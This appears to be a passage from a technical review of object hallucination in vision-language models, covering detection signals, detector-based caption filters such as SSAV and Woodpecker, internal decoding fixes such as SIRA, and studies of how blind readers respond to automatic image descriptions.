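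The choice of heads mattered. The researchers trained a second adapter in the same way on randomly chosen heads from the same layers. On a separate set of 200 images, 40.0% of its captions named an absent object, which was no better than the original model. The rate for the adapter on the selected heads was 10.0% on those images but 26.5% on the main set, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The control also doesn't show that the selected heads improved the model's use of the image, because they could be the heads through which training most easily makes captions shorter and more cautious.

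The study above covers one older model and one prompt. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, looked for similar structures in five models, including Qwen3-VL-8B. They added noise to the visual tokens until the answers were no better than chance, then restored one component at a time to see which ones brought the right answer back. Some components had a larger effect when the model was right, and others when it hallucinated. Weakening the second group reduced hallucinations by up to 76%, and accuracy fell by at most two points. The tests used yes-or-no questions, so they don't show how weakening these components would affect the length or coverage of a caption. When the model hallucinated, the components that normally supported the right answer also tended to support the wrong one, which suggests that the visual side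 of a model can contribute to errors too.

### Equal attention, different causes

Sandhu and colleagues started from the idea that a model attends less to the image when it names an absent object. Wang, Yang and colleagues dispute this in *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026). They compared real and hallucinated objects in LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions of 500 COCO images. In layers 20 to 27, where attention to the image was strongest, the model attended to the image about equally when naming either kind of object. Both findings can be true, since an average over all heads can hide differences between individual heads.

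The difference was in the content of the regions that received the attention. It was visible with the logit lens, a technique that applies the model's output layer to an intermediate vector to see which word it is closest to. When the model wrote "suitcase" for a real suitcase, the vectors from that part of the image gave "suit" and "lug", the beginnings of "suitcase" and "luggage". When it wrote "cell phone" for a blurry patch on the ground, the vectors gave no matching word.

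To find the cause of each error, the researchers covered the image regions that received the most attention and had the model write the caption again. If the false object disappeared, they attributed the error to visual uncertainty, such as mistaking a round, ceramic-looking area for a bowl. If the object remained and the attention moved elsewhere, they attributed the error to context, such as naming a microwave in a kitchen that had none. Visual uncertainty was about twice as common. This ratio is rough, because covering part of an image can change a caption in other ways, but it suggests that language priors are not the only major cause.

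Different causes need different remedies. Covering the shiny edge of a napkin removes the misleading evidence if the model mistook that edge for a fork, but does nothing if the model named a fork because of the word "plate". For errors that come from a word, the researchers mix the logits from the most attended image region into the model's output, so that the region's contents have more influence on the next word.

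With both remedies, CHAIRₛ for LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 49.8% to 26.8%. On AMBER, the share of descriptions with an error fell from 32.0% to 14.7%, while coverage hardly changed (51.0% before, 51.2% after). This is a better trade-off than the head study achieved, although the tests differ. CHAIRₛ fell less for the newer Qwen2-VL-7B, from 31.4% to 24.0%.

Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *HaloProbe*, explain why studies of attention can reach opposite conclusions. In captions of 5,000 COCO images, real objects received more attention than hallucinated ones on average. But at most positions in the caption, hallucinated objects received as much or more. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within each group reverses when the groups are combined. A made-up example shows how it happens:

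| Object | Attention, early in caption | Attention, late in caption | Share of mentions that are early | Average attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.20 | 0.10 | 80% | 0.18 |
| Hallucinated | 0.22 | 0.12 | 20% | 0.14 |

Attention to the image falls as the caption gets longer. Hallucinated objects usually come later in the caption, which lowers their average attention to the image. Repetition lowers the average for real objects, because captions repeat them more often and later mentions get less attention than the first.

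HaloProbe, the detector that these researchers built, therefore keeps the two kinds of information apart. One estimate, *g*, gives the probability that an object is real based only on its position and repetition. Another, *f*, also uses attention and the model's confidence, but its training data contain equal numbers of real and hallucinated objects for each combination of position and repetition, so it can't rely on those alone. The final probability is

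*fg* / (*fg* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *g*))

If the internal signals give 0.6 for the fork, the result is 0.93 when *g* is 0.9 but 0.39 when *g* is 0.3. The same signals can therefore lead to opposite decisions early and late in a caption.

A language model, GPT-5, then removed the objects that HaloProbe had flagged. For Qwen3-VL, the share of captions that named an absent object fell from 24.8% to 12.2%. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stayed at 74.6, so the filter probably removed some real objects too. For LLaVA-1.5, the share fell from 51.6% to 17.6%. It was 20.0% without the detailed attention values and 37.4% without position and repetition, so a large part of the benefit came from information available from the caption alone.

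### Can internal signals replace a detector?

Internal signals need no second vision model and can flag a word as soon as the model writes it. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, from October 2026, compared seven such signals with the much simpler rule that an object is more likely to be hallucinated the later it appears in the caption. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated object gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 50%. Averaged over six models, position scored 79.7% and the best internal signal 81.3%. The difference was larger for newer models such as Qwen3-VL-8B, on which position scored 73.9% and the best signal 79.3%.

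A signal can be accurate simply because it changes with an object's position in the caption. To check this, the researchers took objects from the fifth sentence or later and deleted all earlier sentences. In a second version, they replaced those sentences with neutral text, which removed the content but kept the object late in the caption. A signal that changes only in the first version depends on position.

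They also replaced each image with a blank gray one while keeping the original captions and labels. A signal that depends on the image should then no longer distinguish real objects from hallucinated ones. The table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5-13B.

| Signal | What it measures | Share of the change due to position | Performance with a blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAS | attention to earlier caption words | 98% | almost unchanged |
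| SVAR | attention to the image | 93% | almost unchanged |
| GLSim | similarity of the word's vector to the image patches and the end of the prompt | 67% | just above chance |
| Contextual Lens | similarity of the word's vector to the image patches | 20% | just above chance |
| Internal Confidence | how well the image patches alone predict the word | none | at or below chance |

The two remaining signals, which use only the probabilities of the output words, also fell to chance or below.

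PAS and SVAR kept working without a picture, so they can't have been measuring whether the objects were in it. They mostly measure how much text comes before the word. Attention weights add up to 1, and every new word in the caption takes a share, so later words tend to give more attention to the text and less to the image, whatever the image shows. Objects named late in a caption are more often wrong, so measuring the amount of preceding text is enough to score well on ordinary captions. In a few cases among the other models, a signal responded to both position and the image.

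The shortcut fails when the model describes objects in a different order. When LLaVA-1.5-13B was asked to describe the smallest and least obvious things first, as a tool for blind users might be, hallucinations came much earlier. PAS and SVAR then did little better than guessing, even for objects that also appeared in the ordinary captions.

A good detector must be sensitive to the image, but that is not enough. The researchers also sorted the hallucinations by source, counting an error as language-based if the model still predicted the false object from the same caption with a blank image. The five signals in the table clearly outperformed the two based on output probabilities on these errors, but had no consistent advantage on the errors that depended on the image. Internal signals therefore seem best suited to catching a fork that the model names because of the word "plate", and less useful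 when it mistakes a napkin for a fork. In the second case, the signals come from the same image vectors that led to the error, while a separate detector might recognize the napkin.

Many of these methods also rely on outside information about the image. Zohrabi and colleagues trained HaloProbe with labels from COCO, and Sun and colleagues used three open-vocabulary detectors to label the data for theirs. *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (Song, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measures how widely attention spreads over different kinds of things in an image, so it needs a separate model to divide the image into labelled regions. Its AUROC on LLaVA-1.5-7B was 76.6%, compared with 74.9% for the best earlier method tested.

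They also used the signal to change the model's attention, but this correction can easily go too far. At the recommended strength, CHAIRₛ fell from 47.9% to 24.2% and recall from 78.1% to 68.2%. At a slightly higher setting, CHAIRₛ fell to 1.4%, but recall fell to 8.9% because the model had almost stopped naming objects.

Combining signals is more promising than using any one alone. In the October study, word position alone had an average precision of about 0.51 on LLaVA-1.5-13B, compared with 0.23 for random guessing. Adding PAS and SVAR raised it only to 0.53, but adding the other five signals brought it to 0.71. The output probabilities contributed 0.05 of that, though they were weak on their own. The researchers recommend comparing any new internal detector with word position and testing whether it responds to the image at all.

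## Image descriptions for blind readers: saying only what a detector confirms

The methods described so far correct text that a model writes freely. A stricter design assembles each description from a detector's labels, so it mentions only objects the detector has found. Facebook (2016) took this approach with automatic alt text. Alt text is a written description attached to an image for people who use screen readers, which are programs that read aloud what is on a screen. Many photos on Facebook had none, and for those photos a blind user heard only the sharer's name and the word "photo".

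Blind readers have the most to gain from a strict filter, because they can't check the picture for the objects a description mentions. They also can't tell when the filter has left out an object that is there.

### Automatic alt text

Facebook began with about 100 concepts. It chose them for their prominence in users' photos and for how accurately its neural network recognised them, and it avoided any that were open to interpretation. The list included "baby", "eyeglasses", "snow", "bicycle", "tennis" and "pizza".

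Each concept had to reach a precision of at least 0.8, and some reached 0.99. A detector score of 0.8 doesn't guarantee that precision, because the same score can be reliable for one label and unreliable for another. A developer can meet a precision target by testing each label on photos with known contents and raising its cutoff score until enough of the detections are correct.

The program then put the labels in a fixed order. It first gave the number of people, estimated from the number of faces, and whether they were smiling. It then listed objects, starting with the most confident detections, and ended with the setting. A typical result was "Image may contain: two people, smiling, sunglasses, sky, tree, outdoor." The program used "may contain" because nobody had checked the description.

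No language model takes part in this process, so the word "plate" can't lead to a false "fork". The detector still makes mistakes, and they add up as they do in a long caption. If five labels are each independently right 80% of the time, the whole sentence is correct only 33% of the time.

The main drawback was limited coverage. The system found at least one concept in more than half of the photos on Facebook, but none in a great many others. Even a correct list could miss the point of a photo. In *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values*, Hanley, Barocas and colleagues give the example of a post about a long-awaited Sunday outing, where the alt text lists only pizza and food. Microsoft Research's *Alt text that informs* describes a study participant who responded to the labels "a person, shoes, a tree" by joking about what the person was wearing besides the shoes.

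Facebook accepted this drawback because of interviews with blind users. Schiller and Farivar (2017), in *Accessibility Research*, report that a wrong item could often be worse than a missing one. For example, if the system labels a small woman as a child, a reader who knows that their friend has no children might write an embarrassing comment. Participants also disliked hearing how confident the system was, which made it seem robotic or ominous and less believable. The team removed the confidence figures and raised the threshold.

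Wu, Wieland and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic Alt-text*, tested Facebook's automatic photo descriptions for two weeks with about 9,000 people who used the app with VoiceOver, Apple's screen reader. They randomly assigned people to receive the descriptions or not. Around 550 people in the survey sample identified themselves as blind or visually impaired. When asked about the last few photos they remembered, 73% of the group without descriptions said it was extremely hard to tell what the photos were about, compared with 42% of the group with them. In the group without descriptions, 2% found it somewhat easy, compared with 23% of the group with them.

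These are large differences, but the people with the feature knew they were trying something new, which may have made their answers more favourable. They were also compared with people who got almost no description, so the study shows that a short, cautious list is much better than the word "photo", but not that it is better than a longer description with more mistakes. Many users wanted more information. In their written comments, 29% asked for the text inside images and 26% for more detail about the people, while others wanted the system to find more of the things it already had labels for.

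Facebook replaced this version in January 2021. According to Facebook's *Using AI to Improve Photo Descriptions for People Who Are Blind* (2021), the new version recognised more than 1,200 concepts, after training on billions of public Instagram images and their hashtags. A separate detector supplied counts and positions, so a description could mention that two of five people were in the centre. Users could also open a panel with more detail. The company still left out any concept it couldn't identify reliably, because screen reader users had told it that accuracy mattered most. In November 2021 it also stopped naming the people in photos, as part of a wider reduction in its use of facial recognition.

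### How readers treat a wrong caption

The Facebook survey asked whether photos were easy to understand, not whether readers understood them correctly. *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* (MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues, 2017) examined what happens when the caption is wrong. The researchers gave six blind Twitter users 14 tweets with full-sentence captions from a Microsoft system. Four captions were completely wrong. The researchers warned everyone that captions would sometimes be wrong, and some captions began with a statement of doubt.

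Participants believed many of the wrong captions anyway. In one tweet, Hillary Clinton urged people to disprove the claim that "our best days are behind us". The photo showed her walking onto a stage, but the caption described a man doing a skateboard trick at night. One participant reasoned that the tweet would make sense if the skateboarder was an older man. She had rated her trust in captions at only 50% and usually asked her daughter about a photo before sharing it, yet she said she would probably have retweeted this one. Another participant heard a caption that described a photo of two statues as someone holding a tennis racquet. The photo accompanied an article about gay people in Italy, and the participant suggested that the player might be gay.

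A wrong object in a description can therefore mislead a reader about more than that object. These readers assumed the object was there and made up a story to explain it.

The researchers then tested whether different wording would make people more sceptical. In an online experiment, 100 blind and visually impaired people each read ten tweets with captions. Half of the wordings stressed the chance that the caption was right ("There's an 80% chance that's a cat") and half the chance of an error ("There's a 20% chance I'm wrong, but I think that's a cat"). Some people got percentages and others got phrases such as "I'm pretty sure", which made no significant difference. Stressing the chance of an error did, as these average ratings show:

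| Rating | Stresses being right | Stresses being wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in captions that didn't fit the tweet (out of 3) | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| How much those captions helped in understanding the image (out of 5) | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| How much captions that fit the tweet helped (out of 5) | 3.8 | 4.0 |

The effects are small, and the last row is a reason for caution. Two of the four captions that fit their tweets also named something that wasn't in the photo. One, for a tweet about wildlife photography, described a bear in the water when the photo showed two otters. The other described a plate of food with broccoli when the photo showed pasta with pesto and basil, and the system assigned that caption a 94% chance of being right. The warning made people more sceptical of captions that sounded odd, but they found the plausible ones slightly more helpful. That is a problem for current models, because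 errors from a language prior are usually plausible, such as a nonexistent fork beside a plate, which the reader has no reason to doubt.

A warning is also useful only if the confidence estimate behind it is accurate. For a tweet about an alligator on a golf course, the system reported 98% confidence that the photo showed a horse.

Facebook's researchers and MacLeod's team drew different conclusions from similar reactions. Facebook's researchers treated disbelief as a design fault, while MacLeod's team wanted readers to be more skeptical when a caption was likely to be wrong. Both positions are reasonable for the systems in question, since a list with a high precision target deserves more trust than sentences from a captioning system that was often wrong.

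### Assistants that write freely

Description apps now use vision-language models, which write full paragraphs and answer questions about a photo. For *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026), Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues built one such app with OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, basing it on Seeing AI and Be My AI. Thirteen blind people and seven with low vision used it for two weeks and kept diaries. *Towards Understanding the Use of MLLM-Enabled Applications for Visual Interpretation* (2025), which appears to describe the same study, reports 553 entries, about two per person per day. With that much use, even a low error rate would regularly produce wrong answers.

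Readers miss many of these errors. In *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, Hong and Kacorri (2024) found that participants noticed only about half of the mistakes an object recognition tool made. The tool gave labels rather than long descriptions, so the figure may differ for current assistants. A longer description offers more clues that something is wrong, but it can make a mistake more convincing.

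Garg, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, studied product photos that were blurred, badly framed or rotated, as is common when the photographer can't see the screen. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, described a box of Pillsbury devil's food cake mix as Purina Fancy Feast dry cat food and added details of the lettering and a small round logo. A filter that checked only for common objects would have let this through, because the photo did contain a box. The successors to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o may make fewer such errors, but those that remain will be no easier for a blind reader to catch.

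Blind users check what they hear by comparing answers from several AI tools and asking other people. *Misfitting With AI* (Alharbi, Lor and colleagues, 2024) examines this practice among others. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) proposes to help by showing readers where descriptions of the same image differ. Disagreement is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Zheng and colleagues found that most false objects recur when the prompt changes, so a reader who compares two answers could easily find the same false object in both.

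It can also be hard to tell whether the photo or the model caused an error. The *Preliminary List of Accepted Papers* (2025) for UIST, a conference on user interfaces, includes a study by Yilin Tang and colleagues of how blind and low-vision people perceive hallucination in these models. Its title begins "This is My Fault", Really? A person who knows that their photos are often blurred may well blame the photo for an error the model would have made with a sharp one.

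### An invented object or a missing one

Whether a doubtful object belongs in a description depends on what each error would cost the reader. Let *p* be the probability that the object is there, *I* the cost of mentioning it if it isn't, and *M* the cost of leaving it out if it is. Mentioning it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*I*, and leaving it out has an expected cost of *pM*. Mentioning it is better when

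*p* > *I* / (*I* + *M*)

Here are four cases with invented costs:

| What the description might mention | *I* : *M* | Mention it if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| A child in a friend's photo | 4 : 1 | 0.80 |
| The name of a medicine | 99 : 1 | 0.99 |
| A dog in the reader's own family photo | 1 : 1 | 0.50 |
| A step down in the path ahead | 1 : 9 | 0.10 |

The first row only roughly matches Facebook's minimum precision, because precision is an average over all the photos that get a label, and the least certain labels are correct less often than average.

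Medicines are the clearest case for strictness, since a wrong name could lead someone to take the wrong drug. If the assistant reports that it can't read the label, the reader can take another photo or ask someone. But if a filter deletes a doubtful warning without saying so, the reader could believe that there is no warning. Saying "part of the label is unreadable" is safer than guessing or leaving the text out. Object detectors offer little help here, because they can confirm that a bottle is present but not which medicine it contains.

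In navigation, whether a false mention or an omission is more dangerous depends on the object. An, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How Blind and Low-Vision Individuals Prefer Large Vision-Language Model-Generated Scene Descriptions*, note that complex environments can pose serious risks to blind and low-vision people. Someone who hears about a step that isn't there slows down for a moment, but someone who isn't told about a real one may fall. For a pedestrian crossing, the false mention is more dangerous because it could send a person into traffic, while an omission usually means a longer walk. A single threshold for all objects would therefore be wrong for some of them. Relying on any of these descriptions alone would also be unwise when a mistake could cause an injury.

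A strict filter removes the most value for the least benefit when it is applied to family photos. The reader often knows who was there and can ask about anything that sounds odd. Details such as an expression or a cake half out of the frame may be the reason someone shared the photo. Participants in *The Effect of Computer-Generated Descriptions on Photo-Sharing Experiences* still used simple descriptions to recall and organise their own pictures, but a list such as "two people, smiling, outdoor" could describe many photos in the same album. Mistakes matter more once the reader comments on a photo or shares it, because other people will see them.

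Some readers would rather have more detail and accept the risk of errors. One of MacLeod's participants, a software developer, was shaken to learn how wrong the captions had been but still wanted more information, because he could decide for himself whether to trust it. Another preferred less information, provided she could rely on it when she shared a photo. In *Context-Aware Image Descriptions for Web Accessibility*, some participants favoured short summaries and others rich detail, and participants wanted to control the length themselves.

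Facebook's 2021 version partly met this demand with a short description by default and a longer one on request. The users Facebook consulted wanted more information about photos from friends and family and less about others. However, both descriptions used only concepts that had passed the same strict test. An assistant could include less certain details in the longer version and mark each one as doubtful, so that readers could still keep to confirmed details when checking a medicine, for example.

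## Deleting unsupported objects with a detector: Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification

Facebook's photo descriptions contained few false objects because a program built them from a detector's labels. Vision-language models generate free-form text, so a filter has to find the doubtful objects after the text is written. Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification (SSAV), which Ren and colleagues published in September 2026, extracts the objects from a caption, checks each with a detector and deletes those without support. Its main addition to the basic check is a stricter test of whether the detector has really found an object.

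A single detector score is an unreliable basis for deleting an object. The score changes with the wording of the query, as Thakur and Singhal showed with "person" and "human", and a patterned background can produce a high score for something that isn't there. SSAV therefore queries the detector four times about each object and checks whether the results agree.

### From a caption to boxes

A program first searches the caption for words on a fixed list of object categories and their synonyms. It treats each category it finds as a claim that the object is in the photo. Anything outside the list stays in the caption unchecked. In 500 captions by LLaVA-1.5-7B, the program found 1,569 claims, about three per caption.

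For a claim about a bench, the four queries are "bench", "a photo of bench", "an image containing bench" and "bench in the scene". OWL-ViT, the open-vocabulary detector, processes each query separately and returns boxes ranked by score. For each query, SSAV uses the position and score of the top box and the score of the second-ranked box. Neither the detector nor the vision-language model needs further training.

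### Scoring a claim

The semantic score is the average of the four top scores:

S_sem = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄) / 4

Averaging reduces the effect of one odd wording. But four high scores could come from four different parts of the photo, so SSAV also computes a spatial score. It links any two of the top boxes whose overlap is at least 0.5, where overlap means the area they share divided by the total area they cover. The largest group of linked boxes marks the best-supported location, and three numbers describe it:

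- Persistence, ρ, is the share of the four queries whose top box belongs to the group.
- Overlap, *u*, is the average overlap between pairs of boxes in the group. A group with only one box gets 0.25.
- Dominance, *d*, measures how clearly the top box beats the runner-up for the same query, averaged over the group. It is 0.5 for a tie and approaches 1 for a clear winner.

For a single query, dominance is o₁ / (o₁ + o₂), where o₁ and o₂ are the odds, s / (1 − s), of the top box and the runner-up. A top score of 0.40 and a runner-up of 0.22 give a dominance of 0.70.

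The spatial score is the product of the three numbers, and the final score is the geometric mean of the two parts:

S_spa = ρ × *u* × *d*

S = √(S_sem × S_spa)

Here are two invented claims, one about a dog that is in the photo and one about a bench that isn't:

| | Dog (present) | Bench (absent) |
|---|---|---|
| Top scores for the four queries | 0.42, 0.38, 0.40, 0.36 | 0.40, 0.12, 0.15, 0.11 |
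| Semantic score | 0.39 | 0.195 |
| Persistence | 1 | 0.5 |
| Overlap | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Dominance | 0.7 | 0.55 |
| Spatial score | 0.56 | 0.165 |
| Final score | 0.47 | 0.18 |

A filter using only the first query and a threshold of 0.35 would accept both objects. With SSAV's final score, any threshold between 0.18 and 0.47 keeps the dog and rejects the bench.

The program compares each final score with a fixed threshold and deletes the phrases that name rejected objects. If deleting a phrase would break the sentence, the program replaces the phrase with neutral wording. The rest of the caption stays the same, and the model doesn't regenerate any text.

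The spatial score can also lower the final score of a real object. If the photo shows two similar dogs and the four queries split evenly between them, persistence falls to 0.5 and dominance to about 0.5. With everything else unchanged, the final score drops from 0.47 to 0.28, although the photo now contains more evidence of dogs. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and expect similar trouble with small and partly hidden objects.

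### What the filter removes from captions

In captions that three older models wrote for 500 COCO photos, SSAV lowered both the share of captions that mentioned an absent object (CHAIRₛ) and the share of object mentions that were wrong (CHAIRᵢ).

| Model | CHAIRₛ before | CHAIRₛ after | CHAIRᵢ before | CHAIRᵢ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.4% | 32.8% | 13.8% | 8.2% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 60.0% | 36.0% | 17.3% | 10.1% |
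| MiniGPT-4 | 32.0% | 19.4% | 9.2% | 6.0% |

Any filter that deletes as many claims would produce some of this improvement. To measure how much, the researchers deleted the same number of claims at random from LLaVA's captions. CHAIRₛ fell to 43.4%, which accounts for 6.0 points of SSAV's 16.6-point reduction. CHAIRᵢ fell only to 12.5%, so deletions based on the detector were clearly better than random ones.

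The simplest part of the method, averaging the four query scores, produced most of the benefit. Without the spatial score, it gave a CHAIRₛ of 33.0% and a CHAIRᵢ of 8.8%. The spatial score alone did about as well, and combining the two improved only CHAIRᵢ, to 8.2%. The researchers give no caption results for a single query, so it is unclear how much four queries improve on one.

The geometric mean can also be replaced with the lower of the two scores, which distinguished real from false claims equally well. The geometric mean had an AUROC of 84.6%, while an ordinary average reached 81.2%, because a high score on one part can make up for a low score on the other.

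The effect on coverage is harder to judge because the paper has no figure for the unfiltered captions. The filtered captions mentioned 75.7% of the objects in the photos. Some real objects were lost, since SSAV rejected 464 of the 1,531 claims with a clear label and only 373 were false. Even if it had caught every false claim, it would have deleted about 90 others, nearly all of them about real objects. The actual number is probably higher, since a third of the filtered captions still named an absent object.

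In one example, LLaVA described zebras among trees and added a bench, and SSAV removed only the bench. Another deletion is more debatable. A caption for a photo of a baseball game mentioned a player preparing to catch a ball, and SSAV removed the ball because none was visible. But the caption was arguably about what the player was going to do, and the ball may have been just outside the frame, where the detector could not check for it.

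### Answering yes-or-no questions

SSAV also works on direct questions about whether an object is in an image. Here it adjusts the model's answer instead of overruling it. The model's preference for "yes" is the difference between its logits for "yes" and "no", and SSAV changes this to

new preference = logit of "yes" − logit of "no" + λ(S − τ)

where τ is a threshold and λ sets the strength of the correction. The researchers set λ to 3 for LLaVA, 1 for mPLUG-Owl2 and 8 for MiniGPT-4, so the method needs some tuning for each model.

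On POPE, a benchmark in which half the questions are about absent objects, the filter raised LLaVA's accuracy on the hardest questions from 79.91% to 83.08%. The absent objects in these questions often appear with things in the photo, such as a fork when the photo shows a plate. When the absent objects were common ones, accuracy rose from 84.76% to 86.57%, but when they were chosen at random, it fell from 90.33% to 88.54%. LLaVA already rejected most of the randomly chosen objects, so the filter had few errors to correct, and it also turned some correct "yes" answers into "no".

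A stronger correction makes this problem worse. On one set of hard questions, λ = 2 corrected 240 answers but made 109 correct ones wrong. At λ = 5, the net gain was smaller, and the share of present objects that the model identified had fallen from 84.9% to 72.1%.

### When most deletions are mistakes

How much a filter helps depends on how many errors there are to find. Suppose a model's captions contain 100 object mentions, of which 14 are false, about the rate for LLaVA-1.5-7B. A detector rejects 80% of the false mentions and only 10% of the true ones. It deletes

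0.80 × 14 = 11.2 false mentions

0.10 × 86 = 8.6 true mentions

The hallucination rate per mention falls from 14% to 3.5%, but 43% of the deletions remove something that was in the photo. The table shows the same detector applied to models with different error rates.

| False mentions per 100 | False ones deleted | True ones deleted | Share of deletions that are mistakes | Hallucination rate after |
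|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20.0 | 7.5 | 27% | 6.9% |
| 14 | 11.2 | 8.6 | 43% | 3.5% |
| 5 | 4.0 | 9.5 | 70% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 9.8 | 86% | 0.5% |

Once fewer than about 11 mentions in 100 are false, this detector deletes more real objects than false ones. A filter that helps a 2023 model can therefore do more harm than good on a newer one. CHAIR would not reveal the problem, because the hallucination rate falls in every row.

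The true error rate may also be lower, since Feng and colleagues judged more than half of CHAIR's flags on LLaVA-1.5 to be wrong. If that applies here, only about 6 of the 14 mentions flagged as false are actually false, and most of the deletions would be mistakes even for LLaVA.

A better detector helps, but only if it rarely rejects real objects. If 5 in 100 mentions are false and the detector catches 80% of them, it can reject only about 1 in 200 real objects before more than a tenth of its deletions are mistakes. SSAV's fixed threshold guarantees neither the catch rate nor the false rejection rate, unlike filters that set the threshold to meet a chosen error rate.

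### Rewriting instead of deleting

Deletion also loses information when a model misnames a real object. If a caption mentions a chair and the photo shows a sofa, deleting the chair leaves the caption with no seat. *HalCECE* (Lymperaiou, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2025) compared the objects in captions with human annotations and computed the smallest set of changes that would make them agree. Replacements outnumbered deletions in all 15 captioning setups. In short captions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024), 34.6% of the objects needed replacing and 7.1% needed deleting.

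Some of these replacements involved very different objects. The program chose a replacement whenever doing so took a shorter path through WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning, and in one example it replaced a dog with a laptop. Still, a filter that can only delete cannot correct an object even when the right replacement is obvious.

Woodpecker, a 2023 system that rewrites text with a language model, can make such replacements. Yin and colleagues used Grounding DINO as the detector, BLIP-2 as the second vision model and GPT-3.5 as the language model. The system turned the vision models' findings into plain statements, such as "There is no bench", and Yin and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5 to change the text as little as possible to match them. The system also added the coordinates of each object's box so that a reader could check the result.

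Woodpecker instructed GPT-3.5 to check only objects that the text stated with certainty and to skip guesses marked by words such as "maybe" or "likely". The check therefore took some account of how a sentence presents an object, which SSAV's word list can't do.

Woodpecker helped most when one of its vision models could supply the missing fact. On MME, another set of yes-or-no questions, LLaVA's score for counting rose from 95 to 160 out of 200, and its score for color rose from 78 to 155. Its score for object positions hardly changed, going from 53 to 55. GPT-4V also rated the corrected descriptions as more detailed, but the researchers attribute this to the added coordinates.

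A later test on captions was less favorable. *Generate, but Verify* (Wu, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) reported that Woodpecker reduced CHAIRₛ for LLaVA-1.5-7B from 50.0% to 45.8% and CHAIRᵢ from 15.4% to 14.8%, but coverage on AMBER also fell, from 51.0% to 48.9%. For LLaVA-MORE, a newer model, the share of AMBER descriptions with an error didn't fall (36.6% before, 36.7% after).

They blame the number of steps, since a mistake in one step carries over into the next. They were presenting a rival method, but the explanation is plausible. SSAV has fewer steps and reduced CHAIR much more, although it also benefited from checking words from a list chosen for the task.

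A better language model doesn't solve the problem, because it can't recover objects that the detector misses. *RelCheck* (Patil, Saxena and Andreopoulos, 2026) rebuilt Woodpecker with GPT-5.4 mini and tested it on the first version of LLaVA. On POPE questions with randomly chosen absent objects, precision rose from 64.7% to 94.3%, but recall fell from 98.2% to 79.2%. The original recall was misleadingly high because LLaVA answered "yes" to about three-quarters of the questions. The recall after correction is more informative, because it almost matches the 78.7% that Yin and colleagues reported for LLaVA in 2023 with a much weaker language model and the same detector, Grounding DINO.

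Another experiment supports this explanation. They replaced GPT-5.4 mini with the full GPT-5.4 and allowed it more reasoning, but gave it the same evidence. The total MME score fell from 585 to 580 out of 800, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When they added evidence about how objects were arranged, the score rose to 630.

### Correcting the model without a detector

If the detector is the main limit, an alternative is to correct the model internally. Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Really Need External Tools to Mitigate Hallucinations?*, object that external components add overhead. They also criticize methods that compare a model's output for the original image with its output for a blurred copy, because the blur can distort the comparison.

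Their own method, SIRA, makes a similar comparison inside the model. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers, and the first 16 process the image and text as usual. The calculation then splits in two. One branch continues normally, while the other can no longer attend to the visual tokens. SIRA combines the logits of the two branches for each candidate word:

adjusted logit = full + 0.5 × (full − restricted)

As in NoLan, the subtraction favors words that depend on the image, but NoLan's comparison leaves out the image from the start. In SIRA, both branches already contain information about the general scene, so the difference reflects only what the later layers add from the image.

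On AMBER, SIRA reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions that contained an error from 33.7% to 21.6%, while coverage rose from 50.7% to 53.7%. For Qwen2.5-VL, the share fell from 23.6% to 20.2% and coverage rose from 47.2% to 47.8%. Coverage can rise because the model replaces the false word with a different one, which a filter that deletes can't do. On long COCO captions, however, SIRA reduced LLaVA's CHAIRₛ from 50.6% to 43.6%, much less than SSAV did.

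SIRA isn't necessarily faster than using a detector. In tests on Qwen2.5-VL, it made text generation take 1.4 to 1.5 times as long, while SSAV added 16% to LLaVA's running time. SIRA also needs access to the model's internal calculations, which closed models don't provide, whereas SSAV needs only the image and the finished caption.

The main reply to Qin and colleagues is that a model's confidence in its own words isn't independent evidence that an object is in the image, since a model that mistakes a napkin for a fork can be confident about the fork. *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that the probabilities of LLaVA-1.5's output words distinguished real from false objects with an AUROC of only about 70%. When these probabilities were used to decide which objects the model should rewrite, the share of wrong objects on AMBER rose from 7.8% to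 8.5%.

This reply doesn't apply to every internal signal. Yang and colleagues trained a classifier on the attention of all the model's heads, and it reached an AUROC of 93.5%. It still reached 88.2% when they compared only objects of the same category at similar positions in the caption, so it wasn't just measuring position. When they used it to select what to rewrite, the share of wrong objects fell to 4.4% and coverage hardly changed (from 51.0% to 50.8%). For Qwen2-VL, the share fell from 7.4% to 1.9%, but coverage dropped from 68.4% to 55.6%. They trained the classifier on CHAIR's labels, so its training depended on outside information about the images.

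SIRA compares two sets of logits instead of measuring confidence, but other researchers doubt that such comparisons work. In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, Yin, Si and Wang (2025) attribute earlier methods' gains on POPE to two side effects: the methods pushed answers in one direction, and they made the model almost always choose the most likely word instead of sampling from several. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) reports that replacing the comparison with random noise gave equal or better benchmark scores.

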